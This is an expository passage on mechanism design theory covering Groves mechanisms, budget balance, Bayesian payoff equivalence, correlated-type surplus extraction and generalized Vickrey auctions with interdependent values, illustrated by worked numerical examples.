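Suppose a town is deciding where along a street to put a bus stop. Ann could live anywhere on the street, and she loses 10 for each hundred metres between her house and the stop. Her valuation is therefore −10|x − θ|, where x is the position of the stop and θ the position of her house, both in hundreds of metres from the western end. The other residents gain 4 for each hundred metres the stop moves east.

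The efficient decision is to put the stop at Ann's door. Moving it a hundred metres east would cost her 10 and benefit the others by only 4, and moving it west would hurt everybody. A Groves mechanism must then pay Ann 4θ plus a constant. If the town paid her 9θ instead, she would gain 9 by claiming to live a hundred metres further east but lose 10 by having to walk, so she would stay honest. She would also stay honest if the town charged her 9θ. Any transfer cθ with c between −10 and 10 keeps Ann honest, but only c = 4 gives a Groves mechanism.

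The proof fails because the loss to Ann from a small lie is not negligible. Her valuation of a stop changes smoothly with the position of her house unless the stop is at her own door, which is where the efficient rule always puts it.

Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, identified which kinks in an agent's value cause problems. Yoon states the condition in full while extending it to decisions made over time. A type consists of one or more numbers and ranges over a connected open set. The agent's value of a decision must not change too steeply with the type, but it may have kinks if it has a slope on each side.

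Carbajal's condition concerns how an agent's value of the efficient decision for some type θ changes when that decision is held fixed and only the true type varies. Wherever the maximum total value is differentiable, the rate of change as the type approaches θ from below must be no larger than the rate as it moves away above θ. If the type consists of several numbers, this must hold in every direction.

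With the stop at her door, Ann's left slope is 10 and her right slope is −10, so the condition fails. The opposite kind of kink, where the value falls and then rises, satisfies the condition, but it cannot occur where the decision is efficient. The total value of a fixed decision never exceeds the maximum total value, and the two are equal at θ. A curve that touches a smooth curve from below can have a peak there, but not a V-shaped dip, so its left slope is at least as large as its right slope. Together with Carbajal's condition, this makes the two slopes equal, so there is no kink and the slope of h must be zero as before.

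Carbajal proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It is best read as applying to almost all types, since h still has zero slope almost everywhere if there is a kink at one isolated type. It follows that the Groves mechanisms are the only efficient truthful ones if the possible types form an open, convex and bounded set and each decision's value is a convex and bounded function of the type. These requirements are easy to check. For example, an agent who values each unit of a good at θ meets them, because the value of any given quantity is then linear in θ.

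The same condition also applies to affine maximizers, which need not be efficient. Such a rule may weight some agents' valuations more heavily than others' and add a fixed bonus to particular decisions before picking the decision with the highest total. Carbajal showed that the condition determines when an agent's transfers under these rules are unique, up to a term that the agent's own type does not affect.

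### When there are only finitely many decisions

Ann's kink matters because the stop can go exactly at her door wherever she lives. Suppose instead that it can go only at hundred-metre marks. If she lives 30 metres east of a mark, a stop there costs her 3. The next mark would cost her 7 but bring the others 4, so the two marks give the same total value. The first mark is efficient if she lives slightly further west, and the second if she lives slightly further east. To keep Ann truthful in both cases, the town must pay her exactly 4 more for the second mark, as the Groves formula requires. Uniqueness holds however close together the marks are, and fails only if the stop can go anywhere.

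This argument works for any finite list of decisions and doesn't require smoothness. The transfer can depend only on the decision, so h takes one value for each decision. If the domain is connected (in one piece), the types that lead to one decision must border the types that lead to another. At the border the two decisions have equal total value, so agents near it would lie if the values of h differed. These borders link all the decisions, so h has the same value for all of them.

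Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, showed that an even weaker condition is enough: agent i's possible valuations need only be connected once the others' reports are known. In their example, an auctioneer doesn't know whether an item is of high or low quality, but knows that all bids will cluster around either a high value or a low one. A bidder's possible values therefore form two separate intervals. Once the other bids are known, only one of those intervals remains possible, so the Groves mechanisms are still the only efficient truthful ones.

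A single bidder's possible values may also have gaps that the other bids do not remove. Prasad and colleagues mention a developer who will bid over 10 million dollars for land in San Francisco or in New York, but not both, and "click-box" auctions, in which bidders can only choose from fixed amounts. When gaps split the possible values into separate pieces, any efficient and truthful mechanism is a *component-wise Groves mechanism*, which follows the Groves formula within each piece but can use a different value of h in each. The differences between these values of h cannot exceed the smallest loss of total value that an agent would cause by pretending to be in another piece. In an auction of a single item, the gap between the highest value that should lose and the lowest that should win therefore limits how much the price can vary. Fixed amounts spaced a thousand dollars apart allow little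 variation, but the developer's choice between two cities can allow a great deal.

Their two-item example shows what this freedom is worth to a seller. Bidder 1 wants either item A or item B, but not both, and values the one they want at 4 or more. Bidder 2 would pay 3 for B and bidder 3 would pay 1 for A. Bidder 1 in fact wants A and values it at 5, so the efficient decision gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. Three mechanisms give bidder 1 the following prices:

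| Mechanism | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot mechanism | 1 | 3 |
| Weakest-type mechanism | 2 | 4 |
| Best component-wise Groves mechanism | 4 | 4 |

Without bidder 1, the others would get items worth 4 to them instead of 3, so the pivot mechanism's price for A is 1.

In the weakest-type mechanism, which Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry introduced, the seller instead calculates the total value as if bidder 1 were the type that adds least to it. If the seller knows that bidder 1 values something at 4 or more, that type values B at 4. B would then go to bidder 1 and A to bidder 3, for a total of 5. Bidder 1 pays this total minus the 3 that the others actually get, which is 2.

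Both of these are Groves mechanisms, and both charge 2 more for B than for A, because taking B reduces the other bidders' total value by 2 more. A flat price of 4 breaks this rule but is still truthful, because a bidder who wants only A has no use for B at any price. It also raises the most revenue of any efficient, truthful mechanism that never charges a bidder more than their item is worth to them.

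The advantage shrinks if the bidder's tastes are less clear-cut. Suppose bidder 1 might value A at 4 and B at 5. Bidder 1 should still get A, since the total is then 7 instead of 6. But at a flat price of 4, this bidder would gain 1 by claiming to want B and nothing by being honest. To prevent this, the seller has to lower the price of A to 3.

The flat price also works only if the seller is right about the domain. A bidder who values A at 3 should win it, and would under the pivot mechanism, but will refuse to pay 4. A Groves mechanism with a suitable h avoids this risk.

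Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, gave a test for whether payments are unique. It applies to any set of decisions, finite or infinite, and to rules that need not be efficient. With the others' reports fixed, each decision is a point in a network. Honesty requires the difference between the transfers for any two decisions to lie between a lower and an upper limit, which come either from comparing the two directly or from a chain of other decisions. The payments are unique if the two limits are equal for every pair. For the bidder whose value is either 0 or 10, the limits on the price are 0 and 10. For a bidder whose value can also be anything in between, both limits are 5.

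### Groves transfers as the solution of an equation

Where uniqueness holds, an efficient and truthful mechanism can balance its budget only if some choice of the h terms makes the transfers always add up to zero.

Laffont and Maskin found a direct way to check. In their model the decision x is a quantity of a public good, each type θ_i is a single number from an open interval, and everything varies smoothly. An agent who raises their report slightly changes the quantity and their own transfer. Honesty can be best only if these two effects cancel:

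∂t_i/∂θ_i = −(∂v_i/∂x)(∂x*/∂θ_i).

At the efficient quantity, a little more of the good adds nothing to total value, so −∂v_i/∂x equals the others' combined benefit from a little more, ∂S_i/∂x. The right-hand side is therefore the rate at which S_i(x*(θ)) changes with θ_i. Integrating gives

t_i = S_i(x*(θ)) + h_i(θ_−i).

The term h_i is the constant of integration. This derivation covers only mechanisms whose decisions and transfers are differentiable, and Laffont and Maskin acknowledge that Holmström's theorem is more general. But their method produces the transfers explicitly, which helps with questions about the budget.

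Let W(θ) be the largest total value that any decision can achieve. Each agent's value is counted in the transfers of the n − 1 others, so the transfers add up to

(n − 1)W(θ) + h_1(θ_−1) + … + h_n(θ_−n).

The h terms can cancel (n − 1)W only if W is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one agent's type. For smooth valuations, this means that differentiating W once with respect to every agent's type gives zero, which is what Laffont and Maskin's condition amounts to.

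With two agents, balancing the budget would require W to be a function of the first agent's type plus a function of the second's. The effect of the first agent's type on total value would then not depend on the second agent's type. This is impossible if each agent's report always affects the quantity, so no efficient and truthful mechanism balances the budget. The trivial exception is when everyone prefers the same quantity whatever their type, so the town can always choose that quantity and make no transfers.

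### Three people who can balance their budget

With three or more agents, balance is sometimes possible. Groves and Loeb had found a case in 1975 in which each valuation has the form θ_i x − x²/2, so that θ_i is the quantity agent i likes best. The efficient quantity is the average of the types, and W is the square of their sum divided by 2n. Multiplying out the square gives products of at most two types. With three agents, every product therefore leaves somebody out, and the budget balances if

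h_i = −(θ_j² + θ_k²)/6 − 2θ_jθ_k/3,

where j and k are the other two agents.

Suppose three neighbours share a workshop and want it heated for 3, 6 and 9 hours a week, respectively. The efficient choice is 6 hours. Under the formula, the first and third neighbours each pay 1.5 and the second receives 3, so the budget balances. If the third neighbour claims to want 12 hours, the heating runs for 7. The extra hour is worth 2.5 to them, but their payment rises by 4.

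This result can fail after a small change in the valuations. If they have the form x − θ_i x², with positive types, W is n² divided by four times the sum of the types. Its mixed partial derivative with respect to all the types is never zero, so the budget cannot balance for any number of agents. Laffont and Maskin found several more families for which balance is impossible, and conjectured that the earlier quadratic family is the only nontrivial one that permits it.

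Their condition shows that the conjecture is too pessimistic for four or more agents. One example has valuations of the form θ_i x − (2/3)x^(3/2), again with positive types. The efficient quantity is the square of the average type, and W is the cube of the sum of the types divided by 3n². Expanding the cube gives terms that each involve at most three agents' types, so with four or more agents every term omits at least one agent's type. These cases still require the organiser to know a very specific formula for every agent's valuation.

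On broader domains, Green and Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker each proved that no Groves mechanism balances the budget for all the preferences people might have. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that any mechanism nobody can manipulate falls short of a fully optimal outcome for almost all combinations of preferences. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to economies in which people trade private goods. Their result covers every continuous mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy, unless the participants can be separated into groups whose interests never conflict.

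### Returning the money

A seller or town that can't balance the budget exactly can still return part of the surplus. In a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, the winner pays 6. Under a scheme that Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo developed, each bidder receives a third of what the auction would have raised without them. The auction would have raised 1 without the first bidder, 1 without the second and 6 without the third, so the rebates are 1/3, 1/3 and 2, which returns about 2.67 of the 6. Bidders can't affect their own rebates, so this is still a Groves mechanism.

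Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, studied which Groves mechanisms cannot be improved on among those that never run a deficit. They used two standards. A mechanism is collectively undominated if no other in this class returns at least as much in total in every case, and more in at least one. It is individually undominated if no other in this class is at least as good for every agent in every case, and better for some agent in at least one. The collective standard implies the individual one, and they found auctions in which it is strictly more demanding.

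Odahara's *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (August 2026) proposes returning all of the money by keeping bidders uncertain about which payment rule will apply. The seller announces two rules before the auction and picks one afterwards by a procedure that ignores the bids. Under both rules, each bidder makes their normal Vickrey payment. The first rule then splits all the revenue between the second and third bidders, while the second rule gives it all to the first bidder. With the bids above, the net transfers are −6, 3 and 3 under the first rule and zero for everyone under the second, so the budget balances exactly in both cases.

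Neither rule is truthful by itself, but each bidder's worst case across the two rules is always the ordinary Vickrey payment. If bidders judge the auction entirely by their worst case, honesty is still a dominant strategy. The proposal avoids the impossibility by changing the assumption about utility. Agents in the Green-Laffont theorem know the payment rule and value each transfer at its face amount, whereas bidders in Odahara's auction don't know which rule will apply and give no weight to the chance of a rebate.

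If bidders know the probability of each rule, and every rule has some chance of being used, a menu can preserve the average payments only if the original payments balanced, because an average of transfers that sum to zero also sums to zero.

Even with real uncertainty, the incentive to be honest can be weak. The second bidder could bid 8 instead of 6 and still lose. This would leave their worst case unchanged but, under the first rule, raise their rebate from 3 to 4. A bidder who gives even a little weight to that possibility has a reason to lie. Odahara recommends the scheme mainly for organisations that legally cannot keep any money, and considers ordinary rebates more reliable where keeping some is acceptable.

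## Honesty that is best only on average, 1979 to 1999

An auction in which the winner pays their own bid fails the first step of the Green-Laffont proof, because the winner would rather have bid only just enough to win. But a bidder who can't see the rival's bid doesn't know how much that is. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If one bids half their value, the other's best reply is to do the same. By the revelation principle, the seller could instead ask both bidders for their values, give the item to whoever reports the higher value, and charge them half of it.

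In this direct version, a bidder worth 0.8 who reports r wins with probability r and gains 0.8 − r/2 from winning. The average gain, r(0.8 − r/2), is largest at the honest report, r = 0.8, so the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. Its decision is also efficient, but it is not a Groves mechanism, because the winner's price depends on the winner's own report. The uniqueness half of the 1977 theorem therefore fails if honesty only has to be best on average. A weaker form holds for private values if types are statistically independent, but it fixes only the average transfers.

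### The slope of a bidder's payoff

Let q(v) be the probability that a bidder who reports v will win, and U(v) the average payoff of an honest bidder worth v. Suppose this bidder reports w instead. They win as often as a bidder who really is worth w, and pay as much on average, but each win is worth v − w more to them. Honesty is best only if

U(v) ≥ U(w) + q(w)(v − w).

The same reasoning applies to a bidder worth w who reports v. If v is the larger value, the two conditions together give

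q(w) ≤ [U(v) − U(w)]/(v − w) ≤ q(v).

As w approaches v, both limits approach q(v), except at isolated values where q jumps. The slope of U is therefore q(v), and adding up the slopes gives

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ q(s) ds.

This result is called payoff equivalence, and the reasoning is called an envelope argument because the payoff from any fixed report is a straight line in the bidder's true value and U is the upper edge of those lines. Transfers affect the right-hand side only through the payoff of a bidder whose value is 0, so two mechanisms with the same decision rule must give a bidder the same average payoff at every value, up to a constant.

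In the example, q(v) = v, so a bidder's average payoff is v²/2 if a bidder who values the item at zero pays nothing. The item is worth v² to the bidder on average, so the average payment must also be v²/2. In a first-price auction, the bidder wins with probability v and then pays v/2. In a second-price auction, the bidder also wins with probability v and then pays the losing bid, which averages v/2. If both bidders must pay their bids, win or lose, each bids v²/2. In all three auctions, a bidder who values the item at 0.8 pays 0.32 on average.

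Vickrey had found an early case in 1961, and Roger Myerson proved a general version in 1981 for types that are a single number. In *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998), Krishna and Perry extended it to types that list a value for every possible decision. They draw a straight line between two types and apply the same argument along it. The set of types must be convex, as in the best-known corollary of Holmström's theorem, but the transfers need not be smooth.

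### Groves mechanisms on average

The Groves mechanism with every h_i equal to zero is efficient. By payoff equivalence, any other efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism gives each type of agent i the same expected payoff as this one, up to a constant that is the same for all of the agent's types. Adjusting h_i removes that difference, so every efficient Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism gives each type the same expected payoff as some Groves mechanism. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, proved this equivalence for the stage when agents know only their own types. According to Krishna and Perry, Williams assumes that an agent's payoff changes smoothly with small lies, an assumption they do not make.

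Twenty years earlier, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* had stated the result in terms of transfers, for smooth mechanisms and independent types. As in Holmström's proof, let h_i be agent i's transfer minus the others' reported value of the decision. This difference may depend on i's own report. The paper proved that an efficient mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if the average of h_i over the others' types does not depend on i's report.

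The existence half has a one-line proof. Agent i's average payoff is the average total value plus a constant, and honesty maximizes total value in every case. In the first-price example, h_i is −r_i/2 if bidder i wins and minus the rival's report if i loses. Its average is −r_i²/2 − (1 − r_i²)/2, which is −1/2 for every report, as the condition requires.

Uniqueness still depends on the domain. In an example from Krishna and Perry, one bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, while the second bidder's value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The seller runs a second-price auction but charges the second bidder an entry fee of 1/6 for reporting a value of 2 or more. If the second bidder's value is 2, reporting 1 would avoid the fee but lose the item whenever the first bidder's value is between 1 and 2, for an expected loss of 1/6. Honesty is therefore still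 optimal on average, even though the second bidder's payoff is 1/6 lower than in an ordinary second-price auction for values above the gap and unchanged for values below it. But honesty is no longer dominant, because a second bidder who had a value above the gap and knew the first would report 3 would do better to report 1 and avoid the fee.

For some problems the equivalence extends beyond efficient decisions. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) showed that if types are independent single numbers and utility is linear in them, every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart with the same expected utility for every type and the same expected total value. They also found that the result generally fails without those assumptions. Where it holds, requiring honesty to be best only on average does not improve expected payoffs, but it does allow more freedom over who pays whom in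 each case, which matters for the budget.

### Sharing a piano without outside money

Two siblings inherit a piano and want it to go to whichever of them values it more, with no money left over. Their values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Green and Laffont showed with their coalition argument for two agents that no Groves mechanism can generally achieve both goals.

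Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, found a Bayesian mechanism that does. Let g_i(r_i) be the total value that the other agents would get on average, over their possible types, if i reported r_i and the decision were efficient. Each agent receives their own g and pays an equal share of everybody else's:

t_i(r) = g_i(r_i) − [1/(n − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} g_j(r_j).

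The transfers add up to zero because the other n − 1 agents together pay for each g. Agent i's report affects only the first term, which equals the average effect of that report on everyone else. With independent types, honesty therefore maximizes i's average payoff.

For the siblings, g(r) = (1 − r²)/2, so the sibling who reports the higher value gets the piano and pays the other sibling half the difference between the squares of their reports. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the payment is 0.14. A sibling who valued the piano at 0.8 and knew that the other had reported 0.6 would claim 0.61 and pay almost nothing. Without that knowledge, a sibling who claimed 0.61 would run too great a risk of losing the piano.

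The average payoff is v²/2 + 1/6. A second-price auction gives an average payoff of v²/2 and raises 1/3 on average, so the siblings do as well as if they had held the auction and each received half of its average revenue, 1/6, in advance. The mechanism fits the characterization because the average of h_i does not depend on i's report, although h_i itself varies with that report in individual cases.

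### A buyer and a seller who can walk away

Now suppose one person already owns the piano. The seller's value c and the buyer's value v are again independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and trade is efficient whenever v is larger. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked whether any bargaining procedure could achieve efficient trade without outside money if neither person would take part at an expected loss.

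We can answer the question using payoff equivalence, without examining any particular procedure. A buyer who values the piano at v gets it with probability v, so the buyer's average gain must be v²/2 + a, where a is the average gain of a buyer who values it at 0. A seller who values it at c sells with probability 1 − c, so the seller's average gain must be (1 − c)²/2 + b, where b is the average gain of a seller who values it at 1. Averaged over all values, the two gains add up to 1/3 + a + b. But trade creates a total gain of only 1/6 on average. Without outside money, a + b must therefore be −1/6, so at least one of these two, the buyer who values the piano at 0 or the seller who values it at 1, expects a loss.

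In the Arrow mechanism, the buyer pays the seller (1 − c² + v²)/2, whether or not they trade. A buyer who values the good at 0 expects to lose 1/3, and a seller who values it at 1 expects to gain 1/6. A fixed payment from seller to buyer could share the loss differently, but neither it nor any other efficient mechanism could eliminate the loss. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average to prevent it, which is as much as the trade is worth on average.

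Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the impossibility whenever the two ranges of values overlap and every value in each range has positive probability density. Without the density condition, the result can fail. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 gives efficient trade, because both accept it only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, the one case in which the buyer values the good more.

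Without a subsidy, the traders must give up some efficient trades. In the example with values between 0 and 1, under the best voluntary mechanism they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This achieves 27/32 of the possible gain. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game with this outcome, in which both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* recounts several proofs that the inefficiency disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

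Krishna and Perry turned the argument into a general test. Their weakest-type mechanism gives each agent's least willing type exactly what it would get by staying out. By payoff equivalence, no other efficient, voluntary mechanism can collect more from any agent on average. An efficient, voluntary and balanced mechanism therefore exists if and only if the weakest-type mechanism doesn't run an expected deficit. When there is no expected deficit, adding suitable fixed payments to the Arrow mechanism makes everyone willing to take part.

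The siblings pass this test easily because the second-price auction runs a surplus. A town that relies on voluntary payments from residents to fund a project fails it. If the project costs 1 and two residents value it at 0.8 and 0.7, the first pays 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the second pays 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Such payments never exceed the cost and usually fall short, so no efficient and voluntary mechanism can always cover the cost.

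### When one agent's type is a clue to another's

The envelope argument depends on a given report bringing the same average transfer to anyone who makes it, which is true only if every type has the same beliefs about the other agents. If beliefs vary with type, the organiser can use transfers that look fair to one type and terrible to another.

Suppose two bidders can each have a High or a Low value. If one bidder is High, the other is High with probability 0.7. If one is Low, the other is High with probability only 0.3. The organiser offers a side bet that pays a bidder 3 if the rival reports High and costs 7 if the rival reports Low. To a High bidder the bet is worth

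0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0,

and to a Low bidder it is worth

0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 7 = −4.

The organiser can take any efficient mechanism in which honesty is best and attach this bet to a report of High. The bet costs an honest High bidder nothing on average and deters a Low bidder from pretending to be High. The organiser can therefore add a bonus of up to 4 for reporting High without tempting a Low bidder to lie. This makes only High bidders better off, by up to 4, and leaves the decision rule unchanged. With only two possible values, payoffs could vary somewhat under the same decision rule even if types were independent, as in the example with the entry fee. But the values of the item would limit that variation, whereas with this bet the organiser can double the stakes to allow a bonus of 8, and so on.

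The opposite bet lets a seller take all the bidders' gains. It pays 3 if the rival reports Low and costs 7 if the rival reports High, so it is worth 0 to a Low bidder and −4 to a High one. Let a High value be 10 and a Low value 4. In a second-price auction, a High bidder gains 6 when the rival is Low, which is 1.8 on average. The seller can cancel this gain by requiring both bidders to take 0.45 of the bet:

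| Average gain | High bidder | Low bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.45 of the side bet | −1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, and the seller's average revenue rises from 6.1 to 7.9, the full value of the item to the winner. The bet depends only on the rival's report, so it is another h_i term. The auction is therefore still a Groves mechanism, with honesty as a dominant strategy.

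*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gave sufficient conditions for this kind of extraction, even when a buyer's valuation depends on other buyers' characteristics. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) worked out exactly when it is possible for a single item. A sufficient condition is that no type's beliefs are a weighted combination of the beliefs of the agent's other types. If a third type of bidder thought the rival equally likely to be High or Low, for example, the value of any bet to that type would be the average of its values to the original two, so the seller couldn't choose all three values separately.

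Kushnir (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, showed that under that condition, for any Bayesian mechanism, some Groves mechanism gives every type the same expected payoff and produces at least as much total value. The Williams equivalence therefore still holds, but it no longer restricts expected payoffs. When types are independent, h_i adds the same average amount to every type's payoff, but when they are correlated, the organiser can choose h_i to add a different average amount for each type. The Groves family can therefore reproduce any pattern of expected payoffs.

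If anything, correlation helps the existence half. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet were uneasy about assuming independence and proved that, with finitely many types, efficient mechanisms can balance the budget under a much larger class of beliefs. A later survey by d'Aspremont, Cremer and Gérard-Varet, *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, describes a construction that "nearly always" works. It adds to a Groves mechanism a second mechanism whose only purpose is to balance the budget.

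### Can anyone use the side bets?

The bets become very large when types are only slightly correlated. Suppose a High bidder thinks the rival is High with probability 0.51 and a Low bidder thinks so with probability 0.49. To take all of a High bidder's average gain of 2.94, the seller must charge each bidder about 75 if the rival reports High and pay each bidder about 72 if the rival reports Low, even though the item is never worth more than 10. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, object that such mechanisms are unintuitive and may require unlimited transfers.

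According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Jacques Robert showed that full extraction fails if bidders are risk averse or have limited liability. If no bidder in the example could lose more than 10 on the bet, the seller could use it to take only about 0.39 of the 2.94. A cap on transfers therefore restores most of payoff equivalence when correlation is weak. It does much less when correlation is strong, since the bet in the earlier example never cost anyone more than 3.15, which is already below that cap.

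The seller also has to know the bidders' beliefs very precisely. With the larger bet, a Low bidder who puts the chance of a High rival at 0.50 instead of 0.49 expects to lose 1.47 and will stay away. The dominant-strategy version partly avoids this problem, since a mistake about beliefs can drive bidders out but those who stay still have no reason to lie. Collusion is harder to address. Two High bidders who both claim to be Low in the earlier auction gain 6 between them without the side bets and 15 with them.

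Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, questioned whether beliefs usually reveal enough for full surplus extraction. In the example, a bidder's beliefs about the rival reveal the bidder's own value. But two bidders may hold the same beliefs about the rival and still value the item differently, and then no bet on the rival's report can separate them. Kushnir explains that once Heifetz and Neeman dropped the assumption that everyone knows a fixed, finite list of types, they found that the set of beliefs permitting full extraction is small in both a geometric and a probabilistic sense.

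Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong replied in 2013 that the answer changes if the seller accepts almost all of the surplus instead of all of it. By Kushnir's account, they proved that any set of beliefs has others arbitrarily close to it under which the seller can take all but a tiny amount. This still requires enormous bets when the agents' information is nearly independent. Later work found that small transfers can be enough to make agents report honestly when each agent's information adds little to what the others already know.

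R. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the extraction result to continuous types in 1992, so the result doesn't depend on gaps between values. According to Kushnir, they took such results as a reason to doubt that mechanism design, in its current form, describes how real institutions are built.

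## Interdependent values with one signal per agent, 1982 to 2019

In Milgrom and Weber's 1982 auction model, each bidder privately observes a signal, a single number such as an estimate of the oil under a tract, and every bidder's valuation can depend on all the signals. The Groves formula fails in this model, even with two bidders. A modified formula works if each bidder's signal affects that bidder's valuation more than it affects the rivals' valuations, and this formula is unique in much the same way as the original. But under the modified formula, honesty is best for a bidder only if the others are honest too.

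Milgrom and Weber assumed symmetric bidders, so the same formula turns signals into each bidder's valuation. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that the standard auctions are efficient under symmetry. The problem is harder with asymmetric bidders, but a symmetric example is enough to show how the Groves formula fails.

### A price that falls with the winner's own report

Suppose two bidders have signals θ_1 and θ_2, each between 0 and 10, and their valuations of an item are

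v_1 = θ_1 + θ_2/2 and v_2 = θ_2 + θ_1/2.

If the signals are 8 and 6, the item is worth 11 to bidder 1 and 10 to bidder 2. The bidder with the higher signal always has the higher valuation and should win.

The seller could ask for the signals, compute both valuations and charge the winner the loser's valuation, as the pivot mechanism would. If both bidders report honestly, bidder 1 pays 6 + 8/2 = 10. But if bidder 1 reports 6.02 instead of 8, they still win and pay only 6 + 6.02/2 = 9.01.

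With private values, a bidder's report can affect their transfer only by changing the decision. Here, it also changes the seller's estimate of what the item is worth to the other bidder, and a lower estimate lowers the price. Other versions of the Groves formula have the same flaw. If every h_i is zero, for example, a losing bidder receives the winner's computed valuation, and so has a reason to exaggerate their own signal. If bidder 1's signal is 5 and bidder 2's is 6, bidder 1 would receive 8.5 for an honest report and almost 9 for a report just below 6.

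Bidders who do not know the rival's signal still do better on average by slightly understating their own. A bidder who does this saves half the amount of the understatement whenever they win. It makes them lose an item they would otherwise have won only if the rival's signal is almost the same as theirs, when winning would have gained them almost nothing.

### Charging for the lowest winning signal

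The *generalized Vickrey auction* removes this incentive. It gives the item to the bidder with the highest computed valuation, and the winner pays what the item would be worth to them if their signal were the lowest that still wins. In the example, bidder 1 wins with any signal above 6, so the price is 6 + 6/2 = 9 whether bidder 1 reports 8 or 6.02.

At that lowest signal, the two valuations are equal, so the item would also be worth 9 to bidder 2. With private values, bidder 2's valuation would not depend on bidder 1's signal, and the price would be the second-highest valuation.

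Ausubel (2000), in *A Generalized Vickrey Auction*, applied the same rule to several identical units. The winner pays a price for each unit based on the lowest signal that would still have won it. Izmalkov (2004), in *Multi-Unit Open Ascending Price Efficient Auction*, credits Cremer and McLean's 1985 paper with an indirect proof that an efficient direct mechanism exists in this setting.

The auction needs a condition called *single crossing*. In Chung and Ely's form, as one bidder's signal rises and the others stay fixed, that bidder's valuation may overtake a rival's, but a rival's may never overtake theirs. Dasgupta and Maskin require only that, wherever two bidders tie for the highest valuation, each bidder's signal raises their own valuation faster than the other bidder's. The example satisfies the condition because a bidder's signal counts fully towards their own valuation and half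 towards the rival's.

The proof that honesty is ex post incentive compatible is short:

1. Suppose the other bidders report honestly, and let z be the lowest signal with which bidder i would win. By single crossing, i should win with every signal above z and lose with every signal below it.
2. If i wins, the price is v_i(z, θ_−i). This does not depend on i's report, so the report determines only whether i wins.
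3. Bidder i's valuation increases with i's own signal. The item is therefore worth more than the price if θ_i is above z, and less if it is below. An honest report wins in exactly the cases where winning is profitable.

The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds whether or not the signals are statistically independent.

Single crossing is plausible when each signal is a noisy estimate of the bidder's own valuation. Dasgupta and Maskin describe valuations that are the sum of a part common to all bidders and a part specific to each. A company can then learn about both parts of its own valuation from its survey, while a rival could learn only about the common part from that survey.

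### A driller who should lose after good news

Dasgupta and Maskin also give an example in which single crossing fails. Oil sells at 4 a unit. Driller 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, while driller 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. Only driller 1 has tested the tract. If the test indicates θ_1 units of oil, the drilling rights are worth

v_1 = 2θ_1 − 1 and v_2 = 3θ_1 − 2.

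Driller 1 should get the rights to a field between half a unit and one unit in size, and driller 2 should get the rights to any larger one. A better test result makes the rights more valuable to driller 1, but can also mean that driller 1 should lose them.

Suppose the test could show either 0.8 or 1.2 units. The rights are worth 0.6 to driller 1 if it shows 0.8 and 1.4 if it shows 1.2. After finding 1.2 units, driller 1 will admit it only if doing so brings at least 1.4 more money than reporting 0.8 and winning the rights. But if the difference is more than 0.6, driller 1 will also report 1.2 after finding 0.8. No transfers can therefore make driller 1 report truthfully in both cases.

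The example assumes that only the winner can later find out how much oil the field contains. If the drillers' signals were correlated, side bets of the kind Cremer and McLean proposed could make honesty the best strategy on average, but not at every profile of signals, because the two conditions above would still conflict.

### Why honesty is no longer dominant

In the example with two bidders whose signals are 8 and 6, suppose bidder 2 reports 7.8. If bidder 1 reports honestly, they win and pay 7.8 + 7.8/2 = 11.7. But the item is worth only 8 + 6/2 = 11 to them, because bidder 2's true signal is 6. Bidder 1 would have done better to report a signal below 7.8 and lose.

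As in Bergemann and Morris's public-good example, when one bidder understates their signal, the other's best reply can be to exaggerate. If bidder 1's signal is 5 and bidder 2 reports 5.2 instead of 6, bidder 1 can exaggerate and win an item worth 8 for 7.8.

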